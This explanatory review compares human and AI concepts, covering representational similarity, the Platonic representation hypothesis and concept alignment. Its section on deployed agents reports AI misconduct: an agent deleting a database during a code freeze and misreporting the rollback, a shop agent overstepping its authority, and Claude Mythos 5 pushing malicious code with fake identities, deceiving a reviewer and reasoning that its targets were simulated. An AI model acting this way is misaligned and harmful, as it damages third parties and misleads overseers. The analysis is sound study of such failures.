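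Nobody knows whether people would be more consistent than the models, because each person answered only the original version of a question, and only once. Individual people were right 90.8 percent of the time. If they made mistakes at random at that rate, they would get all 16 answers right, four tries at each of four variants, only about 21 percent of the time (0.908¹⁶ ≈ 0.21), compared with 85.8 percent for the best five models. This calculation probably underestimates people's consistency, because real mistakes are unlikely to be that random. Someone who can count the mugs in one picture can usually count them in the next.

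Different models often made mistakes on the same questions. In one group of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. As with the copies of BERT, agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that people would give the same answer.

### Which people set the standard

The human participants in these studies did not represent people in general. Kamath and colleagues recruited English speakers in three wealthy countries. Morosi and colleagues excluded people with language disorders and people who identified as neurodivergent, although people in both groups also give instructions to AI systems. Whether findings from such "standard populations" apply to other people is a central question in *The Native Mind*, Medin and Atran's account of research on how different cultures understand plants and animals.

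Some patterns of inference hold across very different groups of people. *Generic Species and Basic Levels* (Atran, Estin and colleagues, 1997) compared people raised in Michigan with Itzaj Maya living in the Guatemalan rainforest. Both groups relied most on categories at the level of "oak" or "robin" when generalizing about living things.

Other patterns differ between groups of people. People in several countries treat varied evidence as stronger, which psychologists call the diversity effect. For example, a property shared by hippos and hamsters seems more likely to hold for all mammals than one shared by hippos and rhinos. In 1997, López, Atran and colleagues compared Itzaj Maya with students at the University of Michigan, using mammals familiar to each group. The students showed the diversity effect, but the Itzaj generally did not. The Itzaj depend on local plants and animals and know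 far more about them than the students did, so they also considered how the animals live and affect one another.

This difference may come from expertise as much as culture. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* notes that experts often don't show the effect within their own field. It also reports that the effect depends partly on whether people think someone selected the evidence or it turned up at random. Two people with the same knowledge of mammals could therefore draw different conclusions if they made different assumptions about how the examples were chosen.

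The people in a particular study may not show the pattern described in psychology textbooks. Han and colleagues' online participants did not show the diversity effect. GPT-4 did show it when the conclusion was about a whole category, such as all mammals, so it matched the published research better than the people answering the same questions did.

When a model follows an instruction, its inferences should be judged against those of the person who gave it. Suppose a student and an Itzaj hunter each tell a model that two kinds of forest animal have caught a disease, and ask which others are at risk. The student may expect an answer based on which species are closely related, while the hunter may expect one based on which animals share food or bite one another. If the model gives both the same answer, it could meet one person's expectations and mislead the other.

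## Comparing concepts and internal representations

The student and the Itzaj hunter may use the same names for every animal in the forest and still disagree about which animals belong together. Psychologists can only ask people how they group the animals, but researchers can also read the internal numbers that a network uses to represent each animal. Those numbers mean nothing on their own. The fifth number in one network's list has no connection to the fifth number in another's, and the lists may differ in length. Researchers also can't rely on the linear identifiability theorem to match the lists, because it requires exactly equal predictions.

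*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares vision networks with recordings from human and monkey brains. A network's numbers, the electrodes in a monkey's brain and the small volumes of tissue in a human brain scan don't correspond to one another, so researchers compare the relations between items in each system. For example, if a robin is closer to a sparrow than to a trout in both systems, they agree on that relation even if their individual numbers differ.

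### Neighbors and distances

Suppose two systems each place five animals on a line, one mainly by ancestry and the other mainly by how the animals move:

| System | Robin | Sparrow | Penguin | Bat | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Movement | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 12 |

One way to compare them is to count how many nearest neighbors each animal has in common across the two systems:

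overlap = (1/n) · Σ over i of |Nₖ(i) ∩ N′ₖ(i)| / k.

Here n is the number of items, Nₖ(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbors in one system, N′ₖ(i) is the corresponding set in the other system, and the vertical bars denote the number of neighbors the two sets share.

With k = 2, the robin's nearest neighbors are the sparrow and the penguin in the ancestry system, and the sparrow and the bat in the movement system. Only the sparrow appears in both, so the robin scores 1/2. The sparrow also scores 1/2, the penguin and the bat score 0, and the trout scores 1. The average across the five animals is 0.4.

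That level of agreement is worse than chance. Two systems that picked neighbors at random would share k/(n − 1) of them on average, which is 0.5 here.

Another method, representational similarity analysis, measures the distance between every pair of items in each system and calculates how well the two sets of distances correlate. For the ten pairs of animals, the rank correlation is about 0.50. It is positive because both systems put the robin next to the sparrow and the trout far from both birds. This method therefore finds some similarity between the two systems, although the other measure finds none.

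Neighbor overlap can also miss large differences. If the bat moved to 100 and the trout to 150 in the ancestry system, every animal would keep the same two nearest neighbors, even though the distance from penguin to bat would grow from 4 to 97.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like different shadows of the same events, and a capable enough network can recover the structure of those events from either.

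Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks and found that the more capable ones had more similar representations. They then compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They checked whether pictures whose captions were neighbors in a language model were also neighbors in a vision network. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors overlapped with those in the vision networks.

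With ten neighbors compared for each item, the highest overlap was only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two of the ten matched on average. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement was real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why the representations in different neural networks converge. The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to arrive at simple solutions. The paper also shows mathematically that, for some learners, the similarity between the representations of two things reflects how often those things occur together. If accidents and traffic jams occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the similarity is ln 4,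 or about 1.39, plus a constant, whether the learner is trained on photographs or sentences.

This proof assumes that each photograph or sentence captures an event completely, which few do. One reviewer pointed out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". More detailed captions increased the overlap between language and vision networks, so missing information probably explains part of the difference between them.

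The hypothesis gives some reason to expect people and networks to share concepts, because both observe the same reality. One encouraging example is that the distances between colors that a language model learns from text closely resemble the differences people see. But Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks might also converge because engineers try to make them humanlike and run them on similar hardware.

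### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) found that bigger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is that wider representations, which contain more numbers per item, have more opportunities to correlate by accident. If two unrelated representations have widths d and d′, and each number has a variance of 1, their squared covariances across n items add up on average to d·d′/(n − 1) rather than zero. Some networks in this debate have eight times as many numbers per item as there are items in the test.

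Depth has a similar effect. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks will match, so they usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Networks with 32 and 24 layers have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 50.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects as follows:

1. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the right pictures.
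2. Recalculate the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
3. Repeat this many times and find the threshold τ that these scores exceed only about 5 percent of the time.
4. Convert the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ.

For example, if the real score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.20.

Researchers applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision networks. Before correction, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once, appeared to rise with the language model's ability. The correction reduced that correlation from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbor overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. The networks did not agree on distances, even between close neighbors.

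Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks are converging on which items they place near one another. The Platonic hypothesis implies this one, but networks could place the same items near one another without having the same overall arrangement.

### Overall structure and exact distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two differences, the researchers needed a global measure that ignores exact distances.

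They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. For the five animals in the ancestry system, it links robin to sparrow, sparrow to penguin, penguin to bat, and bat to trout. In the movement system, it links robin to sparrow, sparrow to bat, bat to penguin, and penguin to trout. Two of the four links are the same, so the overlap is 0.5.

On the same 204 pairs of networks, tree overlap remained above chance after correction and generally rose with the size of the networks, as neighbor overlap did. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depended on how closely the two networks agreed about its length:

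weight = exp(−|ln(D/D′)| / τ).

D and D′ are the link's rescaled lengths in the two networks, and τ now sets how strict the comparison is. With τ = 1, a link that is twice as long in one network still counts half. At that setting, the networks kept 86 percent of their neighbor overlap and 83 percent of their tree overlap. With τ = 0.01, they kept about 6 percent of each.

The second result uses τ = 0.01, which is very strict. Two lengths that differ by 5 percent get a weight of less than 0.01, and the score has to fall as the comparison gets stricter. The advantage of larger networks also shrank, which is more informative. Larger networks agreed more about which items to link, but size made much less difference to agreement about how long the links should be.

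*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) questions the evidence on both sides. It reports that tree overlap may not be a truly global measure, because it mostly repeats the overlap between single nearest neighbors. In the five-animal example, every link in both trees connects an animal to its nearest neighbor. The paper also attributes the disappearance of the CKA trend partly to how Gröger and colleagues corrected the highest score across layers. It is therefore still unclear whether networks converge on the same overall arrangement.

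*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the link between language ability and neighbor overlap weakens when the test includes many more than 1,024 pictures. The overlap can be only about 1 percent yet far above chance, which the paper interprets as partial, coarse agreement. But a truck's ten nearest neighbors may be other vehicles in a set of a thousand pictures and nearly identical trucks in a set of a million. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the decline to this effect. Two networks could therefore both represent trucks as similar to buses but differ in which two trucks they represent as most alike.

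### What a matching state represents

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even perfect similarity would not determine what a network's states represent. They rely on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a state becomes active when a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. A record of when the state is active is consistent with both interpretations.

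Landau and Keren favor theories on which a state's content depends on its function, including how the rest of the system uses it. Some of these theories tie function to evolution, which would exclude language models. But the philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that learning from success and failure can also give a state a function, so the states of a trained network could have functions too.

Two networks might both have a state that becomes active for pictures of blocked highways, most of which also show flashing lights. If the state responds to the lights, the networks could place the same pictures near each other and still both be wrong about a parade. To find out what the state responds to, researchers would have to change the picture or trace how later layers use the state.

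### Robins, penguins and furniture

The Platonic dispute is mainly about whether networks resemble one another. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compares them with people, using data from three 1970s psychology studies in which people rated how well 1,049 items fit into 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. The researchers took the embeddings of the same words from more than 40 models and used a program to sort them into as many groups as people had used.

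They measured agreement with a score that is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The models averaged about 0.55 in their best layers. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. They also followed one model through training and found that most of this agreement appeared in the first tenth.

The models matched people much less closely on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Shani and colleagues measured how close each word's embedding was to the embedding of its category name, then compared these measurements with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT.

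Typicality affects inference. Under Osherson and colleagues' formula, a fact about robins supports a conclusion about all birds better than a fact about penguins does, because robins resemble more of the other birds. A system could agree with people about which animals are birds and still generalize too readily from penguins.

But closeness to the word "bird" is only one simple measure of typicality, and a network may encode typicality in another way. The result also depends on which layer researchers examine, since the layers that best separated categories captured typicality less well. The method requires access to embeddings, so Shani and colleagues could test only open models, with up to 72 billion weights, and not GPT-5 or Claude.

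They also conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do but lose nuance. Their score rewards groups whose members lie close together in the embeddings. The program that formed the models' groups was designed to keep members close together, so those groups had an advantage over categories that people chose for other reasons.

### Concepts that involve the body

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used ratings, so it could include models whose internal representations aren't available. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, rated about 4,442 words on questions that people had already answered. Some questions were about feelings or general qualities, such as how exciting a flower is. Others were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by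 smelling it, or about movement, such as how much they experience it with their hands.

People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between pairs of people. In 16 of the 28 comparisons for general questions (four models on seven questions), they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, all six of them for GPT-4.

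The researchers also treated each word's ratings as a small representation and measured the distances between words. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people consider pasta more like noodles because of its look and taste. In this comparison, models again resembled people most on the general qualities, and generally resembled them least on movement.

Training on images may bring a model's concepts closer to people's. GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, improved most over GPT-3.5 on questions related to vision. But the two models, both now old, differed in many other ways that could explain this. People blind from birth learn a great deal about color from language, so lacking a sense doesn't necessarily prevent someone from understanding a concept related to it. The gap between models' concepts and people's matters most for requests that depend on how things feel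 or move, such as how to carry a full bowl of soup.

### Comparing brains

If people share a brain design, their internal representations should match one another better than they match a neural network's. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) provides some evidence for this, although it mainly compares people with people. The researchers used brain scans of eight people who had each viewed thousands of photographs. For each person, they trained a program to turn the scans into embeddings, using only scans from photographs the other seven had not seen.

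They then looked for a rotation that would line up one person's embeddings with another's. A rotation preserves all distances, so it can line up two sets of embeddings only if they already have nearly the same shape. They found the rotations without telling the program which scans went with which photographs.

The test used 515 photographs that all eight people had seen. Given one person's response to a photograph, the method picked out another person's response to the same photograph 82 percent of the time, where chance was 0.2 percent. When the brain embeddings were predicted from vision and language networks, the best network reached 51 percent, even though this second method learned from matched examples and could stretch the embeddings as well as rotate them.

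The comparison favors the brains because the same kind of program produced all eight people's embeddings, which may have made them more alike. The distances also matched only partly, with a correlation of about 0.6 between people. The study covers responses to photographs, which are very different from deciding what an instruction implies.

Most research that compares brains with language models uses a looser test. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-scan studies, 22 of which fitted a linear formula to predict brain activity from a model's internal numbers. A good prediction shows that the model contains information related to the brain's response, but the formula can leave out everything else in the model.

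The evidence is mixed on whether larger and better models predict brain activity better. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that they tend to. In one study, however, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed after the researchers corrected for the extra numbers they supply to the formula. In another, a model trained on only 100 million words predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions.

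### From similar representations to similar inferences

Learners tend to extend a new fact to similar things, so a system's neighborhoods affect which inferences it draws. If told that robins carry a new virus, the ancestry system would rank sparrows and then penguins as the most likely other carriers, while the movement system would rank sparrows and then bats. Two systems with the same neighborhoods would probably make the same initial guesses.

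*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) supports this for networks. When two representations were close to maximally similar, they were almost certain to be about equally useful for the task tested. But representations that were not very similar could also be equally useful, because they only had to share the information the task required. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two systems will disagree. The language and vision networks in the Platonic dispute are also far from maximally similar.

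Two networks can represent a situation identically and still draw different conclusions from it. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) prove that simple linear networks can have similar representations but behave differently, or have different representations but behave the same. For example, two networks might both represent the number of blocked lanes as h. If one multiplies h by 10 to predict the delay in minutes and the other multiplies it by 2, the first will predict a delay five times as long. The exception is networks that keep working when their weights are slightly disturbed, which have much less freedom in how they represent a task.

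*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about brains. The usual similarity scores show what a group of neurons does collectively but not how the group is organized, so the paper recommends measuring both.

Large language models can also have humanlike knowledge without using it as people do. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract words, such as "justice". They sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and movement, feelings, social life, and word associations. Models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. The best model's pattern of answers across the words had a correlation of 0.38 with people's, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5.4 and 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimated correlation between two groups of people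 was 0.97.

In a separate test, the same models rated words directly on qualities such as color and emotion. The best model came within about 0.1 of the agreement among people, and larger models did better. The researchers also found internal features in two models that correspond to some of these qualities, and strengthening a feature made the model mention that quality more often. So the models had much of the relevant knowledge but didn't mention it the way people do. One person would match the group less well than the 0.97 suggests, so individual variation may explain some of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

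People also rely on different similarities in different situations. Someone who learns that the virus spreads through shared nesting holes will stop considering ancestry and ask which animals use the same trees. A system could group animals by similarity exactly as that person does and still warn that penguins are at risk, even though they don't nest in trees.

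## What systems at work show about applying knowledge

A model that warns people about a virus in penguins' tree nests may still say, when asked, that penguins don't nest in trees. This gap between stating a fact and using it matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by searching the web, sending messages or running programs. Nobody asks an agent about each fact it needs, so it has to recall the relevant ones without being prompted.

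An AI agent that plans deliveries might read that a bridge is closed and still route a truck over it. It may have failed to connect the notice with the route, understood the connection but had another aim, or assumed the task was a test with no real truck. An observer who sees only where the truck went can't tell which of these happened.

### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic set up the shop, which was a refrigerator, some baskets and a checkout tablet, with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The model was nicknamed Claudius, and its instructions were to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers online and exchanged messages with its customers, who were Anthropic employees.

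Any language model of that generation could explain why a shop must charge more than it pays, but Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

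Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, which amounted to a lower price for nearly everyone who bought from it. When an employee pointed out that Anthropic staff made up about 99 percent of its customers, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic suggests that Claudius's training to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests, and that it also lacked good tools and had trouble remembering things. That willingness could explain the discounts, but not the missed soft drink sale, which would have pleased the customer and earned about $85. Claudius probably never compared the offer with the price, which it would have had to look up. The return of the discounts is harder to explain. The shop's full history was too long for the model's prompt, so Claudius relied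 on notes and may have lost track of its decision to end them. Or it may have remembered the decision and still granted the next customer's request.

Models usually draw conclusions best from facts in the prompt, but Claudius did not always act on those facts. Its instructions described it as a digital agent, but one morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this.

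Anthropic judged that Claudius did worse than a human manager would, but no human ran the same shop for comparison. A human manager would also have had trouble with these customers, many of whom were trying to trick the shopkeeper.

### Better tools and a checklist

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Weekly losses became rare, and the shop opened branches in New York and London.

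One of the most effective changes was prompting Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. It then tended to quote higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. The instruction would have helped much less if Claudius hadn't understood costs, so the improvement suggests that it had the relevant knowledge but didn't reliably use it without a reminder, like Dennett's robot that knew the bomb was on its wagon. But the models and tools changed too, so we can't tell from the sales figures how much the instruction helped.

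Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, and afterwards discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it denied. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop an item's full price rather than part of it. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite the chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for deals.

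The agents still made some odd decisions. After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius proposed to message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a guard, which it had no authority to do, and offered $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another employee proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions for January. Both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts, and the manager then canceled the plan.

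The onion contract is weak evidence that AI systems differ from people, because most human shopkeepers have never heard of that law either. The plan to message the thieves is better evidence, because almost anyone would realize that you can't message people without knowing who they are.

### A database deleted during a freeze

Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin had been building an application with it for more than a week when it deleted his live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Fortune and other news outlets covered the case, relying largely on Lemkin's public posts.

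When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty results and had violated his instructions. It also told him that a rollback would not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from those used in development. He also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything.

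A human programmer would assume that a code freeze also rules out deleting the data. The agent's confession, which makes it seem that the agent understood this and went ahead anyway, is weak evidence about what caused the deletion. A model can write a plausible confession by reading the record of what it did, and "I panicked" is what many people would write in that situation.

Masad's remedy suggests that the agent may not have distinguished the live database from a development copy, which programmers routinely wipe and rebuild. In that case, it lacked a fact about the database but may still have understood the freeze. Running the same task again with the live database clearly labeled would help test this explanation.

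### Replaying an attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran this kind of test after an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

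In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the evaluation, then used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and made up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue from the edited summary, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the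 situation.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 edits in place, it continued to attack, or to prepare an attack, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25.

An explicit order therefore stopped most attacks, but none were stopped by the facts that should have led the model to the same conclusion. One explanation is that Mythos 5 didn't infer from those facts that it should stop while it was working on the task, although it could recognize the harm when a question drew its attention to it. The models' written reasoning gives this some support, since only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. But Mythos 5 may also have recognized the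 harm and given it less weight than finishing the task, while giving a direct order more weight than either.

The gap between models' answers and their behavior also depended on the wording of the questions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three of them showed a clear gap. A question about harm may prompt a model to consider something it would otherwise have overlooked.

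### Reasons for believing in a simulation

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the models' reasons for calling the maintainer simulated, and listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, even though the year was 2026. It also argued that the maintainer couldn't be a stranger because a proper exercise would never involve attacking one, but this assumes what was in question, that the attack was part of the exercise.

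All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than the other models, including less capable ones. It also claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated as an attack went on. The researchers had another model review what Mythos 5 had observed during 25 runs. In 18 of them, the reviewing model judged that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise, and in only one did it judge that the evidence supported a link.

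The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and suggest that training may have favored models that reach whatever conclusions help them complete a task. They had no access to the training data, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the aim of finishing the task influenced what the model inferred, which makes it hard to separate misunderstanding from motive here. People under pressure to finish something also find reasons why a rule doesn't apply to them, but the study didn't compare the model with humans.

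Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer objected to the malicious code, the model called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again. To do this, Mythos 5 had to predict what a human reviewer would believe. But a player in a game might use the same trick on a fictional reviewer, so the deception doesn't show whether the model thought the reviewer was real.

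### Why newer models attack less

To find out whether the behavior was more widespread, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios, again without internet access. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. The rate was 8 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.8, 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

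Identical attack rates can have different causes. When Opus 5.5 did not attack, its written reasoning mostly mentioned harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so the model might have attacked if attacking had been easier.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement in the newer Claude models, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized a test. The possibility of being in an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 percent of runs, and much more often in the reasoning of the newer Claude models.

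A model that suspects it is being tested may hold back less, because it thinks its targets are fictional, or more, because it thinks someone is examining its conduct. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its attacks are hard to interpret. In the original incident, Mythos 5 made a similar but mistaken judgment about real people.

### Which cases become known

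Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, but that search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as severe.

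Four cases in 481 million transcripts and nine in 43 runs are very different rates, but neither measures how often agents fail to apply what they know in ordinary work. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything. The 43 runs involved a hard task with the usual safeguards off, and in some of them faulty instructions made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules.

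Searches for break-ins also miss ordinary lapses, such as a metal cube priced below cost. Project Vend is more informative about such lapses because Anthropic followed one shop for a long time and also reported what went well. The Replit case became known because Lemkin was already writing about his project in public, and hardly anyone would have heard about it if the agent had respected the freeze.

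Even people looking for lapses may miss some of them. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of the incidents at Anthropic, the company's monitoring system would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

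## Ways to secure a match, and their limits

Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching transcripts afterward. Developers would rather know before release whether a system will interpret facts and instructions as people do. Adding a fact's consequences to the training data can help, as can teaching the reasons behind an example, but developers still have to test whether the system applies what it learned to new cases. Other methods are meant to bring a system's concepts closer to people's, or to reveal what the system has concluded before it acts.

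### Inferring concepts along with values

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need concept alignment, meaning that they understand the world through the same concepts, before they can share values. It points out that young children think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A young child and an adult who both want to share some juice fairly may disagree about how to do it because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume.

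Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, had already studied this problem in inverse reinforcement learning. In this method, a program watches someone else's behavior and infers which rewards would explain it. If ζ is the observed behavior and R a possible set of rewards, Bayes's rule gives

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) · P(R) / P(ζ).

To calculate P(ζ | R), the program usually assumes that the person knows how the world works and plans well, which can lead it to infer the wrong values. Suppose Alice can get coffee at a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, but she thinks the building is locked. She goes to the restaurant on Monday and Wednesday. On Tuesday, in another neighborhood where both kinds of shop face the street, she chooses a bakery.

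A program that assumes Alice knows about the unlocked building has to treat at least one of these choices as a slip. If people slip 10 percent of the time and the program starts with even odds between fast food and the bakery, it ends with odds of 9 to 1 that she prefers fast food, because that preference requires one slip and a preference for the bakery requires two. A program that also considers what Alice believes can explain all three choices without any slips, by inferring that she prefers the bakery and thinks the building is locked.

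Rane and colleagues have the program infer both things together. If T̃ is the person's simplified picture of how the world works, the rule becomes

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃) / P(ζ).

They also give an upper limit on the cost of ignoring T̃. Let v₁ be the total reward that a program earns by a policy learned with T̃ taken into account, and v₂ the total for a policy learned without it. Then

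|v₁ − v₂| ≤ [γ · R_max / (1 − γ)²] · d.

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, and d is the greatest difference between what an action really leads to and what the person thinks it leads to. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ)² rises from 90 to 9,900. A small difference in concepts can therefore matter a great deal when the consequences extend far into the future.

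The researchers then asked 100 people to make the same inferences. Participants watched simulated walkers cross simple maps, where blocks represented buildings and lighter squares, called notches, represented the ways through. They judged whether each walker knew about the notches and which of two goals the walker preferred. In three of the four scenarios, 98 or 99 percent of participants identified the preferred goal. In the hardest scenario, where a walker like Alice usually went to the less preferred goal, 70 percent did. The program that inferred concepts and rewards together also got this scenario right, while the standard program gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

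Across the scenarios, people's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint program's answers and at 0.757 with the standard program's. These figures rest on only four scenarios, and the instructions had told participants that walkers might overlook the notches. The experiment therefore shows that people can use such an explanation when someone suggests it, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

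The researchers gave the program the same help by writing both possible pictures of the map into it. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a hard-coded list would be far too short for real life. If Alice avoided the bakery because she thought it closed on Mondays and Wednesdays, a program limited to locked doors would infer the wrong beliefs. People usually clear up these misunderstandings by talking, and the 2024 paper argues that AI systems will need to do the same. But a system that has found a satisfactory explanation for Alice's behavior has no obvious reason to ask her about it.

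### Training on human judgments of similarity

Developers can also try to give a network human concepts directly. A network that judges similarity as people do should generalize more like them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tested this on image-processing networks in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*.

These networks were fairly good at close comparisons, such as those between breeds of dog, but much worse at broad ones. People group lizards with other animals, but one of the networks represented them as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because of color, texture or the background of the photographs.

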